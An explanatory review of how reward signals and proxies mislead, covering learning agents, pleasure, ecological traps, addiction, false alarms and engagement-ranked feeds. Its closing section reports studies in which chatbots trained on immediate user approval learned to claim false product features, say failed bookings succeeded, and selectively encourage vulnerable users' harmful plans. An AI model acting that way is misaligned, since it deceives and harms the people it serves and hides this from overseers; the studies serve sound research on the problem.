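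For the sake of argument, Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's reward as its happiness. On that assumption, happiness is a poor measure of success. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 is happy on every empty square and will probably never find food. The agents that found the most food tended to be moderately unhappy for much of their lives.

Too much aspiration also did harm. In a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, the aspiration-only agent sometimes took three steps to get to food on the next square. Eating sent it back to the start, and each return lowered the value it assigned to the start, so it began to avoid the food. Adding expectations to the reward prevented this. In a separate task with ten options that yielded almost the same amount, aspiration made no difference to performance (4,786 against 4,792 without it) but kept the agents dissatisfied throughout. When the options'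 yields kept drifting, agents collected the most with an aspiration that rose at every step, though the gain was far smaller than the variation between individual runs, and the agents became less and less satisfied.

The results depend on simple learners that explore mostly at random. In the task with ten options, when the rewards were stable and clearly different, a standard method that tracks its own uncertainty beat every version with an aspiration level. The researchers searched for the aspiration levels that worked best, so it remains unclear how an animal would acquire a suitable one. The simulations suggest that comparison may benefit limited learners, but they provide little evidence about whether human dissatisfaction arose in this way.

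### Is pleasure the reward signal?

In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) tested three accounts of how good or bad people feel, which psychologists call valence. Suppose a woman wins $2 after expecting $3, and the option she turned down would have paid $1. If valence follows reward, she should feel good because she won $2. If it follows prediction error, she should feel bad because she won $1 less than she expected. If it follows comparison with the option she turned down, she should feel good because she won $1 more than it would have paid.

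The accounts are hard to separate because they all predict that people feel better when they win more. Parr and colleagues therefore estimated how ratings changed with the money won, expected and forgone, then looked for the mixture of accounts that best reproduced the pattern. For example, if each dollar won raised a rating by 3 points and each dollar expected lowered it by 1, the best mixture would be two parts reward and one part prediction error.

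In the first study, students repeatedly chose between two abstract pictures, saw the payoffs of both, and occasionally rated their current mood. In the second, 191 people recruited online played a similar game but reported how the picture or the payment itself made them feel.

| Share of the pattern explained by | Current mood (79 students) | Feeling about the picture or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |
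| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Comparison with the other option | 0.24 | 0.09 |

All three accounts explained some of the pattern in both studies, but how much each explained changed a lot with the wording of the question. Asking people about a payment probably draws their attention to the payment and away from what they expected. The results are good evidence that valence has several sources, but as Parr and colleagues acknowledge, they don't reliably show which matters most. They also note that small sums in an online game are unlikely to cause strong feelings.

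A third study, with 421 people, tested whether feelings affect later choices. Before each choice, an amount of money appeared in a box. Whichever picture people chose, they had a 50% chance of getting the amount in the box instead of the picture's payment. The picture's payment was never more than five cents either way. When they got it, it felt worse if the box had held a larger sum, and they were then less likely to choose that picture again. The box had nothing to do with the picture, so disappointment about missing the money in the box had lowered their opinion of the picture. This did them no harm, because all the pictures secretly had the same odds. If the odds had differed, the same reaction could have put someone off the best picture.

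These findings count against a simple version of the idea that pleasure is the reward signal, in which people feel good in proportion to what they receive. But "reward" in these studies means money, while the reward signal in a learning model is whatever the brain learns from. Pleasure could still be identical to that internal signal if the signal includes comparisons, as it does in the agents of Dubey and colleagues. This view is harder to reconcile with the finding that money influenced people's choices even after the analysis had allowed for their feelings. If pleasure were the entire reward signal, money should have had no further effect. The researchers' simulations suggest that errors in their estimates of feeling don't explain the result, although a single scale from bad to good may miss part of what people felt.

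### Is signalling usefulness what pleasure is for?

Cabanac's evidence shows that pleasure often accompanies what the body needs. Saying that pleasure has the biological function of signaling usefulness is a further claim about why pleasure evolved. A feeling can accompany useful things without having evolved to signal their usefulness, just as smoke is a sign of fire without having the function of signaling it.

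*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) defends a theory of that kind by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. Dickinson thinks two systems govern behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits, and stays closely tied to bodily needs. The other works with beliefs and goals, and can easily adopt goals that harm the body. Pleasure and pain connect the two systems by changing how much the animal values its goals.

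In one of Dickinson's experiments, a rat drank sugar water and became ill some hours later, but it still went looking for sugar water. It lost interest only after it tasted the drink again and at once felt sick. Its body had already associated the drink with illness, but its goal changed only after it felt the result. This fits well with the view that an animal need not be seeking pleasure. On this view, the rat wants sugar water, and pleasure or nausea determines whether it keeps wanting it.

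Garson extends this to people. He argues that our ultimate desires can be about anything, including other people's welfare, but that they last only if satisfying them, or imagining it, brings pleasure. A desire for world peace can last for decades without being satisfied if imagining peace brings pleasure.

Some useful behaviour might also have evolved without relying on pleasure. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson compare a parent who wants her children to do well with one who wants only her own pleasure and enjoys looking after them. The second parent will stop looking after her children if she comes to believe she will no longer enjoy it, so they expect selection to favour the first. Stephen Stich replies that the belief that care is pleasant might be so deeply rooted that no evidence could change it, which would make both parents equally reliable. Garson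 answers that the pleasure-seeking design still has more parts that can fail. He accepts the argument against pleasure as our only goal, but denies that it counts against pleasure as the means by which goals gain or lose strength.

Sizer's work raises a different difficulty, that pleasure may not be one thing with one function. A good meal, a walk on the beach and an absorbing novel seem to share no particular feeling. If the excitement of pursuit and the contentment of success come from separate systems, each could have evolved for its own reasons. Dayan and a colleague, Aenne Brielmann, however, try to explain the enjoyment of pictures by the same principle as taste. They suggest that a picture pleases us when looking at it better prepares our visual system for what it is likely to see next. That would make beauty a proxy for efficient perception, though Dayan is unsure what "wanting" would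 correspond to in this case.

Garson says it would count against his view if dopamine caused both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, with pleasure playing no part in the strengthening. Pleasure would still accompany useful acts just as reliably, but changing how an act felt without changing the dopamine would not affect whether the animal repeated it. Garson considers the present evidence indecisive.

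## When do evolved rewards lead animals and people astray?

Animals have to choose food, mates and places to live before they know how the choice will turn out. A bird picks a nesting site by what it can see in spring, weeks before it finds out whether its young will survive. It relies on signs that worked for its ancestors, but those signs can fail when people pave, plough or light the landscape. Sea turtle hatchlings, for instance, find the sea at night by heading for the bright open horizon. Where buildings light up the beachfront, they may crawl inland instead, where few survive.

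Ecologists call a habitat an ecological trap if animals prefer it to better habitats, or choose it just as readily, even though they do worse there. The habitat's appeal is then a misleading proxy for the long-run outcome, which is survival and breeding.

### How to show that a habitat is a trap

Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, set three criteria:

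1. Animals prefer the habitat to another one, or choose the two equally readily.
2. A reasonable measure of fitness, such as the number of young raised, differs between the habitats.
3. Fitness is lower in the habitat that the animals prefer, or in one of the two that they choose equally.

Preference is the hardest of these to establish, because a crowded habitat isn't necessarily the preferred one. If a researcher counts 60 birds in a patch of scrub and 20 in the wood next to it, the birds may prefer scrub, or 20 dominant birds may have taken the wood and driven the others out. Better evidence is which habitat migrating birds fill first when both are empty, where the dominant birds settle, or which habitat the birds return to in later years. Experiments that offer animals a direct choice are better still, where possible.

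Robertson and Hutto applied the criteria to 45 papers that ecologists had offered as evidence of traps, either in the papers themselves or when citing them later.

| | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 45 |
| Used the density of animals, nests or territories as a sign of preference | 18 |
| Measured preference in a reasonable way | 8 |
| Met all three criteria | 5 |
| Met all three and repeated the comparison at several sites | 3 |

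Five of the papers that failed used artificial nests, which researchers put out to measure how often predators would raid them. Such an experiment can show that a place is dangerous, but not that any bird would have chosen to nest there.

Many of the researchers behind the other 40 papers were studying something else and had no reason to measure preference, so the low count doesn't mean their papers were wrong. Robertson and Hutto concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both, but their figures don't show which. A later review, *Ecological traps* (2016), points out that most researchers had compared a few neighbouring patches of habitat. Comparisons on that scale can't show whether a trap makes a whole population shrink, which is what conservationists need to know.

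### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies that lay their eggs on dry roads are one of the clearest cases. Light reflected off flat water vibrates mostly horizontally (horizontal polarisation), and many water insects use this to find water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, suspected that asphalt reflects light in a similar way. They worked beside a mountain creek near Budapest, where six species of mayfly swarm over both the water and a road one to five metres away.

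On the road they laid sheets of different materials, each one metre by two, and shuffled their positions. They then counted how many mayflies landed on a square of each sheet, ten centimetres across, in 30 seconds. Adding up their 24 counts of one species on an evening in May 1997 gives these totals:

| Surface | Degree of polarisation | Mayflies landing |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 651 |
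| Matt black cloth | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | 2 |

The black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, and the sheets didn't differ in temperature, so neither darkness nor temperature can explain the difference. When the researchers lifted the black plastic and carried it slowly along, the swarm followed, but only as long as they held it flat. They also netted mayflies over the plastic and released them over another surface, and the insects flew back to the plastic.

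Dry asphalt had a polarisation of about 31% and wet asphalt about 51%, far above the cloths and the foil. The mayflies gathered over the smoothest and darkest parts of the road. A female lays a packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none of those on the road survive.

Robertson and Hutto count this as strong evidence of a severe trap, their term for a poor habitat that animals prefer to a better one. The experiments show clearly which property of a surface attracts mayflies, but they compared sheets with one another, not the road with the creek. Other measurements suggest that the road can be more attractive than the creek. Ripples, stones and overhanging trees made the creek's reflections patchy, while the asphalt's were uniform. The road was also open to the sky, which mayflies need for mating, and its warmth kept them active for about 15 minutes longer. Even if mayflies only chose the road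 as readily as the creek, it would still be what Robertson and Hutto call an equal-preference trap. Other researchers tested dragonflies' preferences directly and found that the insects chose pools of waste oil over water.

### Buntings at the forest edge

Indigo buntings are small North American songbirds that nest where forest meets open ground. In the past, fires and storms created these edges, and relatively few predators lived there. Robertson and Hutto recount that Weldon and Haddad (2005) studied buntings in experimental forest clearings, some of which had more irregular outlines and therefore more edge.

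The males' behavior suggested a preference for clearings with more edge. Older males held territories in these clearings, and males there were more likely to return the following year. Where older males settle is better evidence of preference than a simple count of birds, because older males can usually take the territories they want. But birds that nested closer to an edge, or in a clearing with more edge, raised fewer young in a year, probably because sharp edges also attract the animals that raid nests.

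Cutting the forest had therefore made the clearings both more attractive and more dangerous. A trap can also form when only one of these changes. Asphalt added an attractive surface without altering the creek. In a hypothetical example from Robertson and Hutto, forest managers spray a wood with insecticide. Birds that choose nesting sites by their fresh green leaves settle there as readily as before because the leaves look the same, but there are no longer enough insects to feed the chicks.

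### Is a misleading cue a misleading reward?

Ecological traps are good evidence that an evolved proxy can fail when the world changes, but only indirect evidence about pleasure or any other reward signal. They don't show, for example, that a mayfly finds asphalt rewarding. Reward signals work through learning, and a mayfly that lays its eggs and dies has no chance to learn. Its attraction to polarised light is closer to a built-in policy than to a reward, and the same may be true of much of what draws a bunting to an edge.

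Learning often fails to correct a bad proxy. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) argues that an animal must meet the cue, respond to it, experience the result and then change its behaviour, and that learning can fail at any of these steps. Some mistakes are fatal, and some choices come only once in a lifetime. A frog that leaves after laying her eggs never finds out that the pond dried up and killed the tadpoles. The buntings could have noticed raided nests, yet males in the worse clearings were more likely to return than males in the better ones.

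Gannets come closer to being misled by a reward. These seabirds learn to follow fishing boats and eat the fish that crews throw overboard. The learning works as it should, since the fish are an easy meal for the adult, but they are poor food for chicks. To stop, the adults would have to learn to avoid food that rewards them every time and doesn't make them feel ill.

### Drugs and the error that never reaches zero

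In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model in which addictive drugs prevent the learning that would normally correct a misleading reward. That learning can make a sweetener less appealing with experience, as it did in Dayan's simulation of sweet food without nutrients, because the missing nutrients produce a negative prediction error.

Most addictive drugs raise dopamine, the brain's likely carrier of the prediction error, as *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* notes. Redish supposed that a drug produces some dopamine by its chemical action alone, whatever the animal expected. Leaving out the discount for delay, his rule for the error is:

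error = the larger of r + V(s′) − V(s) + D and D

Here D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine, and the other symbols are the same as before. The error can never fall below D, so it can't shrink to zero as it does with cheese.

Suppose a drug has an ordinary reward of 1, like the mouse's cheese, and a D of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the learned value of a cue that comes just before each reward changes like this:

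| Trials | Cue for cheese | Cue for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 20.58 |

From the fourth trial on, the value of the drug's cue rises by 0.2 each time, without limit, because the error has a lower bound. If the drug only added 0.5 to the error, the cue's value would settle at 1.5, and the drug would be no different from a slightly larger piece of cheese. With the bound, the animal is never disappointed when it takes the drug, so it never learns that the drug is worth less than it predicted.

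Some recordings fit the model. *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as an addiction, reports that in animals giving themselves cocaine, dopamine responds to both the cue and the drug. In ordinary learning, the response shifts from the reward to the cue. The review describes the results of tests in humans as more equivocal.

### Two findings against the model

Suppose a mouse has learned that a light predicts cheese, and an experimenter then plays a sound together with the light before giving the cheese. The mouse learns very little about the sound because the light already predicts the cheese, so there is no prediction error left to learn from. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

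Blocking does happen with drugs, according to *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, so an animal can come to predict a drug fully enough to stop learning about new cues for it. Redish's rule would not allow this, because each dose would produce an error of at least 0.5 however well the light predicted the drug, and the sound would gain value from that error.

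The same paper raises a problem about punishment. Suppose a dose comes with a shock that makes the reward −5. The first term in Redish's rule is then negative, so the error stays at D and the cue still gains 0.2. Under this rule, an animal should ignore the shock from its first dose. In experiments, however, punishment puts animals off a drug early on, and they become insensitive to it only after taking the drug for a long time.

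### A drug that misleads habits more than plans

The paper on the decision hierarchy proposes a different model, which Keramati and Gutkin (2012) had outlined in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*. They wanted to explain why many long-term addicts keep taking a drug although they know it is harmful and want to stop. In their model, the brain makes decisions at several levels, from abstract plans down to habits, and each level learns partly from the value assigned by the level above. A drug adds a little to this signal each time it passes down a level, so the drug's value is exaggerated most at the level of habits.

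As a rough illustration, suppose there are four levels and a drug adds 0.5 at each step down. If the top level values the drug at 1, the levels below would settle at 1.5, 2 and 2.5. A person's considered judgement of the drug could then be quite accurate while their habit of taking it remained far too strong. Because the inflated values can settle, the prediction error can shrink to zero, so blocking can still occur.

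In this model, the timing of punishment matters because habits form slowly. If punishment comes early, while plans still control behaviour, the abstract value of the drug soon turns negative and the animal stops taking it before a strong habit develops. After long use, habit controls behaviour and the same punishment has little effect.

This theory fits the findings on blocking and punishment better than Redish's rule does. But those findings were already known, so explaining them supports the theory less than correctly predicting something new would have. In both theories, drugs are special because they act on dopamine directly. *Disordered gambling* questions whether this can be essential, since a slot machine puts no chemical into the brain. If gambling can produce a true addiction, direct action on dopamine isn't necessary for addiction, though it may make addiction more likely or more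 severe.

### Preferences that don't last

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that the brain rewards addictive choices in the same way as sensible ones. He says addictive choices differ in that people prefer them only for a while.

One common explanation for such temporary preferences is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward rises steeply as it gets close. In a simple version, a reward of size A that is t days away is worth A/(1 + t) now. Suppose a night of drinking on Friday is worth 50, and staying sober brings a benefit worth 100 the following Monday.

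| Day of decision | Drinking on Friday | Staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| Monday before | 10 | 12.5 |
| Wednesday | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Friday | 50 | 25 |

The drinker plans on Monday to stay sober, is undecided on Wednesday, and drinks on Friday. The kind of discount factor used in reinforcement learning would never produce this reversal. If each day of delay took 10% off a reward, the benefit of staying sober would be worth about 73 on Friday, and he would keep to his plan.

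Hyperbolic discounting is well supported in people and animals, but Ainslie doesn't think it is the only reason rewards might lead them astray. A drug or a strong emotion can also briefly make a reward more powerful, and people seem to overlook some of their future appetites when they plan.

Ainslie's view changes the standard by which an addictive reward misleads. If the standard is fitness, contraception is a failure, because it lets people have the pleasure of sex without the children. Ainslie regards it as an improvement in people's welfare. Natural selection built the reward system, but in his view people's goals have to come from the rewards they experience. By Ainslie's standard, the drinker's reward misleads him because it defeats a preference that he holds before Friday and returns to afterwards. Someone who wanted to drink at every point in the week would not be misled, even if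 the drinking shortened his life. Ainslie accepts this, saying that a stable addiction would differ from a normal goal only in its eventual effect on fitness.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Fear and pain can also lead animals astray, but frequent false alarms may be a sign that these defences work. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares the body's defences to a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns the toast. People put up with the noise because an alarm that never went off by mistake would probably miss some fires. Nesse applies the comparison to anxiety, pain, vomiting, coughing and inflammation, which tend to do little harm compared with the harm they may prevent.

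*The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* describes Nesse and colleagues' example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. The noise is too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be clearly a lion. If the impala waits to find out, it may be too late to escape.

Suppose running away costs 1 in lost energy and feeding time, and staying when there is a lion costs 100. The impala should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. At exactly that level of risk, 99 alarms out of 100 are false. Most noises that make it run will be riskier than that, so the overall share of false alarms depends on what the impala hears. Imagine 1,000 noises:

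| Noise | Number | Made by a lion | Cost of running every time | Cost of staying every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 800 | 1 | 800 | 100 |
| Moderate | 150 | 4 | 150 | 400 |
| Loud | 50 | 15 | 50 | 1,500 |

The best rule is to ignore faint noises and run from the rest. The impala then runs 200 times, and 181 of those runs (about 90%) are false alarms. The total harm is 300, including 100 from the one lion it ignores. Running only from loud noises would cut the false alarms to 35 but raise the total harm to 550.

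Each false alarm counts as misleading under the definition used so far, because the impala would have done better to stay and eat. But no other rule based on loudness alone would serve the impala better. So we can't show that a signal is bad just by listing the times it misled an animal. We also need to know how much the errors harmed the animal and what it could have known when it made them.

Better information reduces false alarms without adding risk. If the impala could tell that birds made 100 of the moderate noises, and all 4 made by lions were among the other 50, it would run only 100 times and its total loss would fall to 200. If lions always roared first, it could avoid almost all false alarms.

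The principle is easy to overuse. Well-tuned and badly tuned alarms both produce many false alarms, and we can distinguish them only if we know how often danger occurs and how much harm false alarms and missed threats do. Those numbers are easy to make up for an impala but very hard to measure for a person with panic attacks. They can also change. If the lions disappeared and the impala's fear stayed the same, those 200 escapes would be wasted effort. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes a similar problem in animals that flee from harmless tourists, which can waste considerable time and energy. The animals may have inherited a fear response suited to a more dangerous environment.

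### Is there one mechanism behind all these failures?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that brains, ecosystems and institutions fail in the same basic way, which they call proxy failure. It has several other names, including Goodhart's law. In their account, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select among agents, as when a school system judges teachers by their pupils' test results. They claim that whenever the proxy is imperfect, a pressure arises that makes it a worse guide to the goal. Teachers who drill their pupils for the test get better results, so drilling spreads and the results become a worse measure of education. They add that the failure is often only partial, because other forces can hold the pressure back.

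Possible behaviours compete in the brain, and dopamine helps determine which ones win. A drug habit wins because it is good at raising dopamine, much as a teacher can be good at raising test scores. In ecology, one example of a proxy is the peacock's tail, which peahens use to choose a mate.

Proxy failure, as John and colleagues define it, involves competitive pressure, so it can't account for every misleading case in nature. The mayflies' proxy failed completely without any competition, because a change from outside broke the link between polarised light and water. Nobody chooses road surfaces for their power to attract mayflies, and asphalt doesn't spread by attracting them. The impala's false alarms don't fit either, since they occur at a steady rate even if the alarm never gets any worse. The definition applies best where something gains by scoring well on the proxy, like the breeders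 in the story of the Indian cobras.

One of about twenty commentaries published with the article argues that two of the ecological examples are not failures. One of these is runaway sexual selection, a standard explanation for features like the peacock's tail. If most peahens prefer long tails, a peahen who picks a long-tailed mate will tend to have long-tailed sons, whom other peahens will prefer. The tail may then be unrelated to the male's health and still predict well how many grandchildren she will have. If the standard is fitness rather than the male's health, it's hard to see a failure.

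The commentary also challenges the example of competition among newborn marsupials. Some marsupial mothers bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns have to race for a place. Winning the race is a proxy for being worth the mother's milk. A biologist might understandably not call this a failure, because a newborn that has evolved to be good at reaching a teat has evolved an ability it needs to survive.

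The commentary suggests warning colours as a better ecological example. Bright colours can signal to predators that an insect is poisonous. A harmless insect that evolves the same colours gets the protection without the poison, and the more such mimics there are, the less reliably the colours indicate poison. The commentary stresses that a signal's drawbacks for the animal carrying it influence how far the signal can fail. If bright colours also made insects easier to find, for instance, a harmless mimic would be at risk whenever a predator tried eating a brightly coloured insect anyway.

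Ainslie objects that proxies in the brain differ from the others that John and colleagues describe. A school's test results are supposed to reflect something outside the test, and someone can check whether they do. But in a mind, he argues, a proxy that is rewarding enough can become a goal in its own right, even if it no longer predicts anything. A collector may begin by valuing a painting because Matisse painted it and end up caring about that fact for its own sake.

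Another commentary compares proxies with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for making decisions. Heuristics also rely on proxies, but using them doesn't make them fail. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that his angle of gaze stays constant, without working out where the ball will land. The rule may fail in a gust of wind, but it won't become less reliable as more fielders adopt it, because the ball's flight doesn't depend on how they try to catch it. The commentary suggests that successful heuristics may last because the regulator and the agents want the same thing, whereas in proxy failure they don't. John and colleagues could reply that nobody is rewarding or selecting the ball, so their claim doesn't cover it. But the contrast suggests that an imperfect proxy can stay useful for a long time if nothing would gain from exploiting its errors.

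## What happens when AI is trained on people's immediate reactions?

Many AI systems learn from people's immediate reactions, such as whether they keep scrolling, share a post or give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up. These reactions are a proxy for whether the system served the person well. Training strengthens any behaviour that gets a good reaction, including behaviour that gets one only because people have misjudged it.

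Social media companies depend on such proxies because they have so many posts to choose from. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million daily users of Twitter (now X) write some 400 million posts a day, but each reads only a few hundred. The aim of keeping people entertained is too broad to settle which post someone should see next, so platforms predict how each user will react to each post and put those likely to get the most clicks, replies and viewing time at the top. These reactions are usually called engagement.

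### One user, two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that engagement could mislead even a platform whose only goal was to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

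In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform, and it knows what a visit is usually like. Once there, the user looks at one item after another. If an item hooks the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without thinking about it. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

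- b is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants more.
- W is what the user would have gained by doing something else in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains b − W from each. After that it has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these wastes time worth W. The averages for a whole visit are:

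items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (b − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the reflective self stays away and both averages are zero. Suppose b is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe only the middle column. As it makes its content more moreish, engagement almost triples, then falls to zero when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the content with the highest engagement gives the user exactly zero benefit, the same as never visiting.

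Engagement can also rise because the content has improved. If p stays at 0 and q goes up to 0.9, the user views 10 items and gets a benefit of 20. If q stays at 0.8 and p goes up to 5/6, the user also views 10 items, but the benefit is only 5. A platform that knows only how long people stay can't tell these cases apart.

Content that makes people want more may also be more enjoyable. Suppose b is 3 + p, so that items with more pull are also worth more. The benefit then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p increases to 0.55, and falls after that. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.94, by which point the benefit has fallen to zero. Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their simulations, but with a different cause.

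Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a good proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Maximising engagement then gives users nearly the greatest benefit available. When the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, either it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less per item, like a long series of instructional videos that could have been a single short video.

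The model is simple. It assumes that items come at random, that people predict their own visits accurately, and that their reflective selves are always right about what is good for them. So it can explain how a well-meaning platform might go wrong, but not how often real platforms do.

### What people react to and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person. They also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in a random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

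Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. The table gives the difference between the ranked posts and the recent ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers ordinarily vary):

| | Ranked posts compared with recent posts |
|---|---|
| Users wanted posts like these (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted posts like these (political posts) | −0.18 |
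| Author expressed anger (all posts) | +0.47 |
| Author expressed anger (political posts) | +0.75 |
| Author was hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |

Overall, the ranked feed matched people's stated wishes slightly better than the plain one, but it matched them worse for political posts, which the overall figure doesn't show.

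Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts, about twenty per person, by what each person said they wanted to see. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's top ten. But almost all of the improvement came from dropping posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. What people say they want is therefore also a proxy, and ranking by it may keep them from seeing views they would have benefited from hearing.

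The ratings also describe one moment, so they can't measure how a feed affects people over months. Milli and colleagues mention experiments on Facebook and Instagram, some lasting three months, in which the ranking algorithm didn't significantly affect how people felt about the other political side. Those experiments couldn't detect changes in what people choose to post once they learn what the algorithm promotes.

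Some reactions appear to be better proxies than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in each person's feed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

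The posts people liked or reposted also matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation for replies was close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but the company's ranking code, published in 2023, gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

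Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users argue with a post, the algorithm counts this as interest, and more posts of the same kind follow. Their data on reactions came from only 149 people, and nobody tested the effect of changing the weights, so the loop remains a guess. When they repeated the study, the mismatch held for Democrats, but they found a very slight match for Republicans.

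### Ratings before and after the consequences

The same problem is worse for a chatbot that gives advice, because the advice helps or harms people only after they act on it. People who rate the conversation as soon as it ends are partly predicting how the advice will turn out. The chatbot can make that prediction more favorable by giving better advice or by making the advice sound better than it is.

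*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shop. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and can learn the products' features only by asking a chatbot that has the full list. The researchers trained two versions of the chatbot, using a larger language model to play the customers and judge the service. For one version, the judge compared conversations without knowing how the purchases turned out. For the other, the judge first learned from a simulation whether the product met the customer's requirement, and took that into account.

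They scored each customer's result as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when a suitable television was on sale for $400 scores 0.8.

As the chatbot was trained on immediate judgements, the simulated customers became more satisfied but got worse results. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not.

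The researchers then tested both versions on 200 real people, half with each chatbot. Participants rated the service after choosing what to buy, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
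| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings. Yet customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, which was always an option. Their first ratings were not significantly related to how well they did, whereas customers of the other chatbot who gave higher ratings tended to get better results.

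A simulated outcome is good enough, even though the simulation will contain mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says to the customer. The chatbot therefore can't improve its score by describing a product falsely. It could still learn something false from a wrong simulation. If the simulation assumed that cheap televisions last ten years, for example, the chatbot would learn to recommend them.

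The study also chose an outcome that is easy to simulate. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the customer finds out at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with consequences over many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

### Two users in a hundred

People also differ in how easily a system can win their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on this feedback, then repeated the process with new conversations.

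In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and disliked being told about it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such replies.

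Few real people would reward a chatbot for that, so Williams and colleagues split the users in the second setting into two groups. Most had descriptions that made them independent, and they approved of sensible advice. The rest had descriptions that made them gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the vulnerable users' descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

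A simple case shows why training leads there. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users approve only of good advice, and the other 2 approve only of encouragement:

| What the model does | Share of users who approve |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 98% |
| Encourages everyone | 2% |
| Encourages the 2 and gives the other 98 good advice | 100% |

The worst harm to the two vulnerable users appears in the average as a small improvement. Reading a random sample of conversations may not reveal it either, because a sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users.

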